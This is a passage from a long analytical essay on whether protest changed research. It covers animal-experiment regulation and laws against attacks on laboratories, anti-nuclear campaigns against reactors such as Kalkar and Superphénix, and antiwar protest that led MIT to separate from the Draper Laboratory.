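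The suspension ended the baboon experiments in Pennsylvania, but researchers continued to study head injuries in other animals. Some scientists thought the film had been unfair to the laboratory. The neuroscientist David Hubel said in 1991 that the science in both cases was sound and the people were not cruel, but he conceded that standards of animal care had been lax in a way that was hardly conceivable by then.

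### Lobbyists turn exposure into law

Exposure had already led to a law in 1966, when Congress passed what became the Animal Welfare Act, the first federal law to protect laboratory animals. The American Anti-Vivisection Society (AAVS 2021) traces the Act to a *Life* magazine exposé and to the death of Pepper, a stolen dalmatian who had been sold to a laboratory. The Animal Welfare Information Center says that in the 1960s Congress received more mail about animal care than about civil rights or the Vietnam War. Congress strengthened the Act in 1970 and 1976, before the ALF had made any major raid on an American laboratory. Congress would probably have strengthened it again at some point without the Silver Spring or Pennsylvania cases.

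The dates also limit how far the Pennsylvania break-in can explain the next amendments. Senator Bob Dole held hearings on them in 1983, the year before the raid. Brown held more in 1984, and recalled that testimony from the two sets of hearings was "by and large" the basis for the bill. The Silver Spring case had therefore started the process before anyone had seen the Pennsylvania tapes, though the tapes may well have persuaded some legislators to vote for the bill.

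Lawful lobbying explains much of the rest of why the 1985 amendments passed. Christine Stevens, who founded the Animal Welfare Institute, had pressed Congress on laboratory animals since before 1966 and worked on every amendment to the Animal Welfare Act. Her allies in the Senate included Dole, who became majority leader in 1985, and John Melcher, a veterinarian. The U.S. Congress' *1985 Amendments House Conference Report 99-447* (1985) shows that the House bill had no similar provision, so they needed that influence. The senators attached the measure to a huge farm bill that Congress was very likely to pass.

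This led to two laws, passed within five weeks of each other. The *Health Research Extension Act of 1985* required each institution doing research funded by NIH or its sister agencies to appoint an animal care committee of at least three people, including an outsider. A month later, the *Food Security Act of 1985*, the farm bill, required laboratories covered by the Animal Welfare Act, including private ones, to have committees with an outside member. It also required pain relief, staff training, exercise for dogs and surroundings that would keep primates psychologically healthy.

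These committees review experiments before they start. NIH had been asking institutions to set them up since the 1970s, so Congress gave legal force to an existing idea. Dr Stokes, quoted in the American Veterinary Medical Association article *50 years later, animal welfare act is a work in progress*, says the laws led to careful ethical review before animals are used. But the reviews are not very consistent. In a study published in 2001, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog asked pairs of committees to judge the same proposals, and the two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

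The changes came slowly. Officials received 36,000 public comments on the draft regulations. The Scientist's *Labs Scurry To Meet Animal Care Mandate* reported that the final rules followed years of "bureaucratic tussling" and that laboratories had until 1994 to comply in full. The Department of Agriculture's rules left out laboratory rats and mice, which make up the great majority of research animals, although NIH's rules cover them in research it funds.

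Congress took care to change the oversight of research and leave the choice of topic to scientists. Under the November law, the guidelines on animal care "shall not be construed to prescribe methods of research". A committee could insist on better anaesthesia for a baboon, but Congress had not banned the use of baboons.

### From the 3Rs to a phase-out

Ideas for using fewer animals are older than the militant protests. In 1959 two British scientists, William Russell and Rex Burch, published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which grew out of a project for an animal welfare charity. They proposed three aims, now known as the 3Rs:

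- replacement: use a method that needs no live animals, such as human cells in a dish
- reduction: get the same information from fewer animals, for instance through better statistics
- refinement: cause each animal less pain and distress, for instance with better pain relief

The book had little influence for about twenty years. Campaigners then helped to create demand for alternatives to animal tests. In 1980 Henry Spira, an American activist, ran newspaper advertisements and demonstrations against the cosmetics company Revlon, which tested products in rabbits' eyes. Revlon gave Rockefeller University $750,000 to look for an alternative, and the next year an industry association paid for a new research centre at Johns Hopkins University. Spira's lawful campaign is one of the clearest cases in which protest got neglected research funded.

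Governments later made the 3Rs part of official policy. The American amendments of 1985 set up an information service on alternatives, and Britain opened a national centre for the 3Rs in 2004. Bans on testing cosmetics on animals gave companies another reason to develop new methods. Iain Green, director of the British charity Animal Aid, says the industry first opposed Britain's ban because it thought there were no alternatives, but that the ban became a "game changer" for non-animal methods.

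Policy has moved faster since 2025. That April, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of medicines made from laboratory-produced proteins. It aimed to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. The same month, NIH announced an office to develop and spread non-animal methods, and in July it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals open only to animal studies. EPA returned to its 2019 goal of ending tests on mammals by 2035.

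On 11 November 2025, Britain published its own strategy to phase out animal use in science, but only as fast as the science allows. The strategy includes £75 million for alternatives. The government wants to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to cut one type of drug study in dogs and primates by at least 35% by 2030.

### Who gets the credit?

Officials mostly credit science for the move away from animal research. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, Lord Vallance, Britain's science minister, said that artificial intelligence, genomics and organoids (small clumps of cells that imitate an organ) "finally allow us to see a path" away from animals (Hansard, *Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation of Key National Infrastructure)*, 2026). In the same debate, Lord Trees, a vet, pointed out that animals cost far more than other methods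 where either would work. The FDA likewise promised lower development costs and cheaper drugs.

Party politics helped too. The British strategy fulfilled a promise in the Labour Party's manifesto, although the Conservative Lord Willetts noted that earlier governments had also pursued the 3Rs. In the United States, the White Coat Waste Project has won over many Republicans by calling animal experiments a waste of taxpayers' money. Both parties supported the 2022 law that ended the requirement to test new drugs on animals. The EPA's 2035 goal depended more on who was in power. It dates from Trump's first term, lapsed under President Biden and returned in Trump's second term.

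None of these officials credited disruptive protest. Animal Aid claims that the British strategy "would not exist without" protest in general. Baroness Bennett, a Green member of the Lords, more cautiously said that protest had driven such policies "to some degree". Campaign groups have an obvious motive to claim credit, while ministers may withhold it to avoid rewarding people who block gates.

Bennett's version seems about right. Protest and lobbying made animal experiments an issue that parties wanted to address in their manifestos, while scientific progress determined, and still limits, which tests they could promise to end. The fertility doctor Lord Winston told the Lords that cells in a dish change in ways researchers can't control. Willetts added that international standards often require a company to test a drug on a rodent and a non-rodent before any human takes it, so no country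 can drop those tests alone and expect to sell its medicines everywhere.

### Laws against attacks on research

Legislators responded to raids and threats with new crimes.

| Law | What it covers | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992 | Physical disruption of a laboratory or business that uses animals, through theft or damage worth more than $10,000 | One year, or more if someone is seriously hurt |
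| Britain, 2005 | Crimes and some civil wrongs, or threats of them, meant to make suppliers and others drop an animal research organisation; threats against people connected with one | Five years |
| United States, 2006 | Damage to the property of an animal enterprise or anyone connected with it; threats that make people fear death or serious injury | One to 20 years depending on the harm, or life if someone dies |
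| Britain, 2026 | Deliberate or reckless interference with the use or operation of life sciences sites | One year |

Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992 in response to laboratory raids, which had peaked several years earlier. The laws of 2005 and 2006 were responses to a different tactic, the campaign against Huntingdon's banks, insurers and suppliers. The 1992 Act protected Huntingdon but not the people who did business with it, so Congress extended the protection to them in the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006.

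Prosecutors did not need the wider law to convict SHAC's American leaders. A jury found six of them guilty in March 2006, eight months before the law passed, partly under the 1992 Act. The longest sentence was six years. British courts jailed SHAC organisers for up to 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, which was already a crime.

It is hard to show that the new laws reduced attacks. In Britain, attacks on company property had fallen sharply by the first half of 2005, but Parliament passed its law only in April of that year. In the United States, activists set off a firebomb at a UCLA professor's home fifteen months after the 2006 Act. Long prison sentences probably weakened SHAC more than the new offences did, because they removed its organisers.

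Civil liberties groups worried that the 2006 Act's breadth and its use of the word "terrorism" would frighten lawful protesters. The Act exempts peaceful picketing and lawful boycotts, but five activists challenged it, saying they had held back from protest for fear of prosecution. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2014 because it saw little risk of prosecution, so it did not have to decide whether the fear had silenced anyone.

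### Laboratories as national infrastructure

Britain's newest measure goes further in one respect, because it can apply even when nobody has made a threat or damaged anything. Section 7 of the Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure" such as railways, airports and oil terminals. On 12 February 2026 the government added the life sciences to that list, including drug research and manufacturing, university laboratories licensed to use animals, and the companies that breed the animals.

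Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued that protesters were disrupting supply chains and threatening Britain's ability to make medicines and vaccines in a pandemic. Willetts supported him, saying that British drug companies depend on a very small number of facilities for the animals that international rules require, so a blockade at one could affect the whole industry. Other speakers described death threats, house fires and masked people who sprayed paint on the homes of animal care staff. Viscount Camrose predicted that protesters would only push the research to countries with weaker welfare rules, which is plausible given the experiences of Logothetis and Huntingdon.

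The main objection was that laboratories are not infrastructure. Lord Kerr, a former chairman of Imperial College London, said that no one had mentioned laboratories when Parliament debated the Act, and food distribution or the health service would fit the term better. Kerry McCarthy, a Labour MP, doubted that the country would "grind to a halt" if protesters sometimes delayed deliveries of beagles from MBR Acres, a breeding site in Cambridgeshire.

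The Bishop of Manchester argued that death threats and damage to vehicles were already crimes, so the change could only criminalise conduct that had been legal. Hanson insisted that peaceful protest would remain lawful. But according to Bates Wells, a law firm that represents some of the campaigners, the regulations do not define "interference", so a protester who stands in a driveway can't be sure whether they are breaking the law.

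The regulations were easier to defend in principle than on the evidence. Hanson did not name a medicine or vaccine that protesters had delayed. Baroness Bennett pointed out that Willetts had seen the same kind of protest when he was science minister more than a decade earlier, which makes it less clear why the matter had become urgent. But Lord Trees said the police found their existing powers insufficient, and ministers would have been criticised if they had waited until a drug trial had to stop.

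The Commons approved the regulations by 301 votes to 110, with 26 Labour MPs voting against, and the Lords defeated Bennett's attempt to block them by 295 to 62. Bates Wells reports that police soon used the new power to arrest two protesters outside MBR Acres.

Animal Aid then challenged the regulations in court. According to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*, it argues that Parliament meant the list to contain only infrastructure "essential to national life", and that the government consulted the industry but no animal rights groups. The High Court has allowed the case to proceed but has not yet decided whether the regulations are lawful. It has also given permission for a parallel challenge by the charity Lawyers for Animals and a campaigner from Camp Beagle, the permanent protest camp outside MBR Acres. The judge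 called that claim "arguable and, in any event, a matter of public interest", according to Bates Wells.

Permission means only that a case deserves a hearing, but ministers recently lost a similar case. In 2024, the High Court ruled that an earlier home secretary had acted unlawfully by using regulations to let police restrict protests that caused "more than minor" disruption (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Court of Appeal agreed in May 2025.

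### Did the same protests bring both kinds of law?

In the United States, stricter rules and protection from protesters mostly came from different actions. The 1985 reforms grew out of the Silver Spring photographs and years of lobbying, while the 1992 Act grew out of laboratory raids and the 2006 Act out of threats against Huntingdon's business partners. The Pennsylvania break-in contributed to both kinds of law. Its tapes strengthened the case for oversight, and the raid was one of those that later persuaded Congress to protect laboratories. Because the stricter rules came seven years before the first of the protections, Congress could have passed them without the later crackdown if activists had only exposed what happened in laboratories.

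In Britain the two came almost together. The government published its strategy to phase out animal use on 11 November 2025 and laid the draft regulations before Parliament sixteen days later. The immediate cause of the strategy was a manifesto promise, while the regulations were a response to disruption at sites such as MBR Acres. Hanson presented them as parts of one policy, under which the government would protect laboratories until the animals could be replaced. Critics thought they conflicted. Bennett argued that shielding companies from protest would remove some of their incentive to change. She may be right about companies that choose to test on animals, but those that regulators require to do so can't stop until the rules change.

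Campaigners have made another gain without disruption. British law has long restricted what officials may reveal about animal experiments. *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around animal experiments is unlawful* (Price, 2026) reports that a tribunal ruled this secrecy unlawful in August 2026, in a case brought by Cruelty Free International. If officials now release more about what happens in laboratories, campaigners will have less need to go undercover.

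## Did anti-nuclear protest change nuclear research or mainly the building of reactors?

Anti-nuclear protest affected the building of reactors more than it affected research. Protesters mostly targeted building sites, whereas animal rights activists targeted laboratories and the people who worked in them. In several countries, anti-nuclear protesters delayed or prevented the building of ordinary power stations, and they helped to end two experimental reactors, at Kalkar in Germany and Creys-Malville in France. Laboratory research on nuclear science and safety mostly continued, though protest did change some of it.

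The three activities differ in how much research is at stake. A standard nuclear power station uses a design that engineers have already tested, so scientists lose little if nobody builds it. The first large reactor of a new type is partly an experiment, and if it never runs, its designers never learn whether it works. Laboratory research includes reactor physics and studies of accidents, and much of it can continue in a country with no nuclear power stations.

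### Two occupied building sites

On 18 February 1975, about 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and winegrowers, walked onto a building site near Wyhl, a village on the German side of the Rhine, and stopped the machines. Local people had already spent four years protesting against reactors on both sides of the river, according to the historian Stephen Milder (Environment & Society Portal). They feared for their vineyards and resented officials who limited public debate. They also had reason to think pressure worked. According to the protesters' own account in *Environmentalists Protest the Building of a Nuclear Power Plant in Wyhl* (German History in Documents and Images), the state had dropped plans for a reactor at nearby Breisach just before an election because winegrowers threatened not to vote.

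Police soon cleared the site, but several thousand people took it back and held it for more than ten months, according to Inventing Europe's *The power of the people against nuclear power*. In March 1975 a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let building start while lawsuits were pending. The judges did not believe a delay would cause a power shortage, according to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a comparison of 18 countries. Two years later the court banned construction because of flaws in the design. A higher court overturned the ban in 1982, but the state never built the station.

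The occupation probably did prevent the Wyhl reactor from being built. German utilities finished almost all the reactors they had started by 1977, but the occupiers stopped this one before much of it had been built. Demand for electricity then grew far more slowly than planned, which gave the state a reason not to try again. The plans had assumed growth of 7% a year, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Mass occupation of proposed Wyhl nuclear power plant site in Germany, 1974-1977*. At that rate, demand would have doubled every ten years.

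Other German groups tried to copy the Wyhl occupation and failed. Milder points out that the Wyhl occupiers had spent years building alliances, and that the police had learned from their defeat there. At Brokdorf and Grohnde, in the north, attempted occupations turned into battles with the police, and both power stations eventually opened.

Wyhl also inspired Americans. On 30 April 1977, about 2,000 supporters of the Clamshell Alliance, a New England anti-nuclear group, occupied the site of a planned two-reactor station at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police arrested 1,414 of them and held many for almost two weeks. The occupation attracted national publicity but didn't stop construction, which lawyers later halted for a few weeks in 1978 by challenging the cooling system.

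Seabrook's owners abandoned the second reactor in 1984, when it was about a quarter built. They finished the first in 1986 but could not run it commercially until 1990, and it still runs today. Federal regulators had required evacuation plans after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help write one. The main owner went bankrupt in 1988. By then the cost had risen from under $1 billion for two reactors to several billion for one. Opponents contributed to the bankruptcy mainly through ordinary politics. In 1979 New Hampshire barred the company from charging customers for a station that was not yet producing power, which made the station harder to finance.

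### Falling demand, interest rates and accidents

Utilities had strong reasons besides protest to cancel reactors. American demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and then slowed sharply. Interest rates also rose, which matters for a nuclear station because most of its cost comes before it sells any electricity. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 12%, a two-year delay for any reason adds $254 million to the debt. American utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not start the decline.

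But protesters caused some of the delays, so we can't treat money as a completely separate explanation. Kolb cites an estimate that, without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements, German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour instead of 14.7. The estimate probably overstates the effect of protest, since regulators would have tightened some requirements anyway. Still, long delays, such as a five-year wait for a permit, also gave utilities time to find out that they didn't need a reactor.

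France faced the same oil crisis as Germany and had protests about as large, yet it built nearly all the reactors it had planned. The main parties supported nuclear power, and a state-owned utility could borrow cheaply. Opponents sued over more than fourteen planned stations between 1975 and 1981 and almost always lost. In 1981 the new Socialist government cancelled one station, at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was strong. It also made small cuts to the rest of the programme because it expected a surplus of electricity.

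Germany issued no construction licences for nuclear power stations between July 1977 and July 1982. Kolb attributes much of this to disruptive protest, which he says split the two governing parties. The dates partly support this explanation. About 10,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf in late 1976, many of them fought the police, and a proposed moratorium then won considerable support within both parties. However, Kolb's first example of the effect of disruption, a stricter atomic law from August 1976, is weak evidence for his explanation, because the law came before Brokdorf and he says the earlier protest at Wyhl had caused no crisis beyond its own region.

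The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 affected opinion everywhere but increased protest in only some countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests reported by a national newspaper in each of four countries. They found a steep rise in Germany, small rises in France and Switzerland, and no rise in the Netherlands. Protest grew so much in Germany because a movement was already active there. It was campaigning against a plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, that would have extracted plutonium from used fuel, and 80,000 people had demonstrated at Wackersdorf less than a month before the disaster. The Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, leaving protesters with little to oppose.

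### Kitschelt's four countries

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered the best-known explanation of why similar movements got such different results. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt sorted the four countries by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the government could carry it out.

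| Country | Access for opponents | Government's ability to carry out policy | Main tactics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Elections, lobbying, a referendum | Policy changed |
| United States | Open | Weak | Hearings, lawsuits, lobbying | More access for opponents; building bogged down |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations, mass demonstrations, lawsuits | Stalemate |
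| France | Closed | Strong | Occupations, mass demonstrations | Little change |

The argument is that people will take a hearing if they can get one, and will confront the government if they can't. Whether they stop any reactors depends partly on how easily courts, states and local authorities can obstruct the government's plans.

The scheme is plausible, but each combination has only one country, so anything else that distinguishes Sweden from France, such as its size or party system, would explain the results equally well. Kolb tested the idea on 18 countries and scored openness with six measures, including federalism, referendums and the power of the courts. Across all 18, openness had no significant relationship with the share of planned reactors that a country failed to build or had to close. The relationship became significant only after he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway,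 where opponents had stopped nuclear power before it began. Disagreement among political leaders was a better predictor both with and without those four countries.

Kolb also ranked Germany among the most open systems and Sweden among the relatively closed, almost the reverse of Kitschelt's scheme. Openness is a shaky explanation if two careful scholars can disagree this much about which systems are open.

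Kolb's own test has problems too. His variables overlap, since countries with divided leaders also tended to have hostile publics. His measure counts planned reactors that were never built, even though some were cancelled because demand fell. Both studies also measure success mainly by power stations, so neither shows whether protest changed research.

### What a breeder reactor does

The breeder reactor is a better test of whether protest changed research, because engineers were still trying to make it work on a large scale. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which an ordinary reactor mostly can't use as fuel, so it relies on the rarer uranium-235. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases two or three fast neutrons, which the reactor slows with water or another material so that they split more atoms.

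A breeder reactor does not slow its neutrons down. Its core contains plutonium mixed with uranium, and a "blanket" of uranium-238 surrounds the core. Some neutrons split plutonium atoms and keep the reaction going. Others enter uranium-238 atoms, which then turn into plutonium. The reactor breeds fuel when it makes more plutonium than it consumes.

Supporters claimed that breeder reactors could get 50 to 100 times as much energy from the same uranium. The *Mémoire à l'attention de la Commission d'enquête sur Superphénix* (1998), from France's Ministère de l'Aménagement du Territoire et de l'Environnement, explains why this was difficult. Superphénix, the reactor at Creys-Malville, could have gained only about 3% more plutonium a year. Even without losses, it would have needed more than twenty years to produce enough for a second reactor. A factory also had to extract the plutonium, which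 can be used in bombs, from highly radioactive fuel. Most breeders are cooled by liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

### Kalkar never starts

Builders began work on the Kalkar breeder reactor, near the Dutch border, in April 1973. The first plans set a fixed price of 500 million marks, but the finished reactor had cost about 7 billion by 1985, according to KuLaDig's *Kernkraftwerk Schneller Brüter Kalkar* (2012). About 40,000 people demonstrated there in 1977 but did not stop the work. A local farmer, Josef Maas, had also taken the project to court.

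The reactor still needed a permit from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to load its fuel. According to Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA 1998), the state announced in July 1986 that it would not grant one, citing technical problems. The governing Social Democrats also argued that no reactor was completely safe, that nuclear power was expensive and that coal, gas and energy savings could replace it.

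The announcement came three months after Chernobyl, but the state government had turned against the project years earlier. KuLaDig says the government was already moving against nuclear power in the late 1970s, and repeats a report that before the 1985 state election ministers had privately decided never to let the reactor run. Chernobyl made the refusal easier to defend and much harder to reverse.

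The federal government supported the Kalkar reactor and might have fought harder for it, but the operators had lost interest. Demand for electricity was growing slowly, and Germany had more uranium than planners had expected. Keeping the idle reactor ready cost 105 million marks a year. The federal research minister cancelled it in March 1991.

Protest was probably necessary for this result. Without a strong anti-nuclear movement, the state would have had less reason to refuse the finished reactor a permit, and engineers would probably have run it for at least a few years. The reactor would still have been very unlikely to lead to a fleet of German breeders, because the economic case for them had already collapsed.

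### Superphénix starts, stops and closes

Superphénix was about four times as powerful as Kalkar. Some 20,000 people demonstrated at the site in July 1976, and between 40,000 and 60,000 in July 1977. The second demonstration turned violent, and one protester died. Kolb says the French movement lost much of its credibility and never fully recovered. Construction continued, and the reactor reached full power in December 1986, eight months after Chernobyl.

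Then in 1987 operators found a sodium leak in a tank used for moving fuel, and the reactor was shut down until January 1989. In 1990 air got into the reactor and contaminated the sodium, and that December the roof of the turbine hall partly collapsed under snow. According to the environment ministry's memo, the station produced electricity in only 28 of its first 78 months. In that period, sales brought in about 1.1 billion francs and basic running costs were about 4.2 billion. Construction had cost 26 billion francs, compared with a 1976 estimate of 14 billion.

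From 1992 the delays were mainly legal and political. The government demanded a new public inquiry and better protection against sodium fires. In 1994 it gave up on breeding fuel and turned Superphénix into a research reactor to study how to destroy long-lived nuclear waste. The reactor worked well in 1996. But in February 1997 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled its permit because the inquiry had considered a power station and the permit was for a research reactor.

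Opponents had brought that case, and they had won in the same court before. The cities of Geneva and Lausanne and several environmental groups had persuaded it to annul part of a 1989 permit, according to Année politique suisse's *Surgénérateur Superphénix de Creys-Malville*. Defenders of the reactor blame such lawsuits for most of its idle time. Contrepoints' *Annexe Arrêt de la centrale de Creys Malville* (2015) counts 54 months of administrative stoppages in eleven years and claims that none were justified on technical or safety grounds. That seems too generous to the reactor, since some of the waiting followed a breakdown and the safety authority itself had recommended the work against sodium fires.

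The government could have issued another permit for the reactor, but the Socialists won the 1997 election in alliance with the Greens, who had made closure a condition of their support. The prime minister announced the closure that June. The ministry of Dominique Voynet, the Green environment minister, called it "a political decision" in a memo. The ministry also wrote in the memo that closure removed a risk to the public, but the government told parliament in another answer, published by the Assemblée nationale, that safety was not the reason. In *Question écrite n° 7972*, Voynet's ministry stressed that France had plenty of uranium and enough conventional reactors.

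| Cause | Kalkar | Superphénix |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Indirect but important: helped to turn the state government against it | Demonstrations failed; lawsuits and the Greens' rise affected the closing date |
| Cost and demand | Large: operators lost interest | Large: no prospect of competing with ordinary reactors |
| Technical trouble | Small: it never ran | Large until 1992 |
| Party politics | Decisive: the state refused the permit | Decisive for the date |
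| Accidents elsewhere | Chernobyl hardened the refusal | Little visible effect |

The record in other countries suggests that breeders would have failed commercially even without protest. The United States cancelled its Clinch River breeder in 1983, mainly over cost and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Britain stopped paying for its prototype in 1994 after years of faults. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium fire in 1995, and its operator then hid information about it. By 2010 six countries had spent more than $50 billion on breeders without producing a commercial model, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010). Protesters affected when two reactors closed and whether researchers could use the one at Kalkar at all, but probably not whether the technology succeeded.

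### Research budgets and laboratories

Nuclear fission and fusion received about three-quarters of the public money that members of the International Energy Agency spent on energy research in 1974, but only about a fifth by the late 2010s. Their share fell partly because governments spent more on renewable energy and efficiency, so the drop doesn't measure how much they cut nuclear research.

Budgets for breeders are clearer. Fast reactors took a large part of American spending on civilian nuclear research until the early 1980s, as Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, explain. The French memo gives these figures:

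| Programme | Earlier spending | Later spending |
|---|---|---|
| American breeders | $700 million in 1977 | $400 million in 1984, $35 million in 1987 |
| French breeder research, without the building of Superphénix | About 40 billion francs from 1960 to 1986, or 1.5 billion a year | 6 to 7 billion francs from 1986 to 1998, or about 0.5 billion a year |

Spending fell by about two-thirds in France, where protesters had little influence on nuclear policy, and by even more in the United States, where no mass protest movement had formed around the Clinch River breeder reactor. That points to economics as the main cause. Spending on safety research is harder to track because governments often report it together with other work on reactors. In the United States it grew after the Three Mile Island accident and later shrank, which suggests the accident affected it more than the protests did.

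Germany provides the clearest example of a laboratory that lost an experiment. *Die Geschichte von Bau und Betrieb des deutschen Schnellbrüter-Kernkraftwerks KNK II* recounts the history of KNK II, a small experimental breeder reactor at the Karlsruhe research centre. Operators shut it down in August 1991, five months after the government cancelled the Kalkar breeder. KNK II had little purpose once Germany no longer planned larger breeders. Other nuclear research in Germany continued. A new research reactor near Munich started up in 2004 despite local opposition, and it produces neutrons for physics, materials science and medicine.

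In Denmark, protest helped move researchers to a different subject. The government shelved its plans for nuclear power in 1976, when polls showed strong opposition, and parliament formally gave them up in the mid-1980s. Denmark's nuclear laboratory, Risø, increasingly worked on other sources of energy and became a leading centre for wind power research. The oil crisis also contributed to this change by making wind more attractive.

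Protests over nuclear waste had the most direct effect on what nuclear scientists studied. In the late 1980s, residents of several rural areas in France fought test drilling for an underground waste store, and in 1990 the prime minister suspended the drilling. A law of December 1991 then ordered up to fifteen years of research on three options: burying the waste, storing it for long periods near the surface, and separating out the longest-lived elements to convert them into other elements. The same law gave Superphénix its second role. Nuclear scientists had already worked on all three options, but the law barred the government from choosing burial until scientists had reported on the alternatives.

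### Protesters hire their own experts

People who challenged a reactor in court needed someone who could read its safety documents, and most German nuclear engineers worked for the industry or the state. In 1977 veterans of the Wyhl campaign and sympathetic scientists founded the Öko-Institut in Freiburg to provide independent advice. In 1980 the institute published *Energie-Wende*, a study of how Germany could prosper without oil or uranium. The title, which means "energy transition", later became the name of the country's energy policy.

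The institute is one of the more durable results of the Wyhl protest. Its founders wanted research that neither industry nor government was funding, and they did it themselves. Official bodies gradually began to use its staff. In 1999 Lothar Hahn, one of its nuclear experts, became chairman of the commission that advises the federal government on reactor safety. The Greens controlled the environment ministry by then, so the appointment reflected political power as well as expertise.

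Critics also did some of the research on Kalkar. Around 1980 a parliamentary commission paid for two studies of the reactor's risks, one by the official safety organisation and the other by a group of sceptical scientists. In the United States, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which grew out of protest against weapons research at universities, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. Regulators held long hearings on these systems in 1972 and 1973, then tightened their rules. In both countries, critics influenced safety research more through technical arguments than by occupying sites.

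### Nuclear research and policy in 2026

Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023, but its scientists still study reactor safety and waste disposal, partly because neighbouring countries run reactors near the border. The federal government has also promised large sums for fusion, which joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Elsewhere in Europe, governments have been moving back towards nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Sweden, which voted in 1980 to phase out its reactors, now offers state support for new ones.

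France plans new conventional reactors, but its work on fast reactors has been less steady. After closing Superphénix, the government said it would continue this research, and the smaller Phénix reactor ran until 2009. In 2014 the head of the French atomic energy commission discussed a successor, ASTRID, with members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2014). The commission shelved ASTRID in 2019 because uranium was cheap and the reactor would have been expensive. No large protest campaign had opposed it. Yves Bréchet, the government's former chief adviser on atomic energy, told parliament that giving up fast reactors showed that France had stopped planning strategically (Bréchet, *Audition à l'assemblée nationale*, 2022).

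Russia still runs two large fast reactors. In Wyoming, the company TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled fast reactor with federal support, but it will run on enriched uranium and is not meant to breed plutonium.

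## What happened when protesters targeted research on university campuses?

By the 1980s, hardly anyone still wanted to pay for breeder reactors, but in 1969 the US military wanted much more weapons research. So when antiwar protest led MIT and Stanford University to give up large research organisations, the work continued under new owners. A bombing in Madison, Wisconsin, killed a physicist but barely affected the military centre it targeted. The clearest case of protest ending a campus study is a medical study at Harvard, which ended just after the faculty had voted to let it continue.

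### A one-day research strike

MIT was the Pentagon's leading university contractor. MIT spent $176 million on research in fiscal 1969, and two of its laboratories, Lincoln and Instrumentation, accounted for almost 70% of that, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, built devices that let a craft track its own position without any outside signal. These devices guided both the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's nuclear missiles.

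On 4 March 1969, students and faculty at MIT held a research stoppage to protest against military work. Two new groups organised it. The Science Action Coordinating Committee, made up mostly of students, wanted a strike, while the Union of Concerned Scientists, a faculty group, wanted public discussion. According to minutes kept by administrators, several of the faculty sponsors would probably have objected to any call to stop work. The faculty group then persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, which a review excerpted by Bunk, a history website, describes as "defanging" the strike.

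The stoppage can't have interrupted the laboratories' work for more than a day. One participant, writing in Inside Higher Ed fifty years later, was no longer confident that it had achieved anything lasting. But the stoppage made the two laboratories a campus issue, and the students followed up within weeks.

### MIT gives up the Draper Laboratory

In April the student group asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on all weapons research. He refused and appointed a 22-member panel, which included students and laboratory staff. The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but move them towards civilian problems and reduce secrecy. In October MIT's governing body decided that the university should not take on new work on weapons meant for deployment, but could still advance technologies with military uses.

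Draper thought the plan to convert his laboratory to civilian work would fail. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that the laboratory received about $27 million a year from the Pentagon, half its budget, and that he expected some investigators to leave because there was too little money for civilian projects. Radicals also expected the plan to fail. In *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969), the November Action Coalition called it "nothing but a fraud", a charge the laboratory's new director denied.

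On a November morning, 375 of the coalition's supporters linked arms outside the laboratory's entrances. Police cleared them in half an hour and made one arrest, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (1969). The laboratory had reopened by 9:45.

In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, but keep Lincoln. He cited the October policy. A vice president explained in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* that Lincoln's research was "not so close to the hardware". This distinction was odd for anyone mainly concerned about Vietnam, because Lincoln had developed a radar for finding enemy soldiers in the jungle.

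Protest almost certainly caused the separation. MIT had run the laboratory since the 1930s, and nothing suggests that the university was planning to give it up before the spring of 1969. Some officials tried to reverse the decision because they feared for MIT's finances and public image. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), the student group would have accepted either separation or conversion to unclassified civilian research, but many activists opposed separation because it would leave the weapons work intact.

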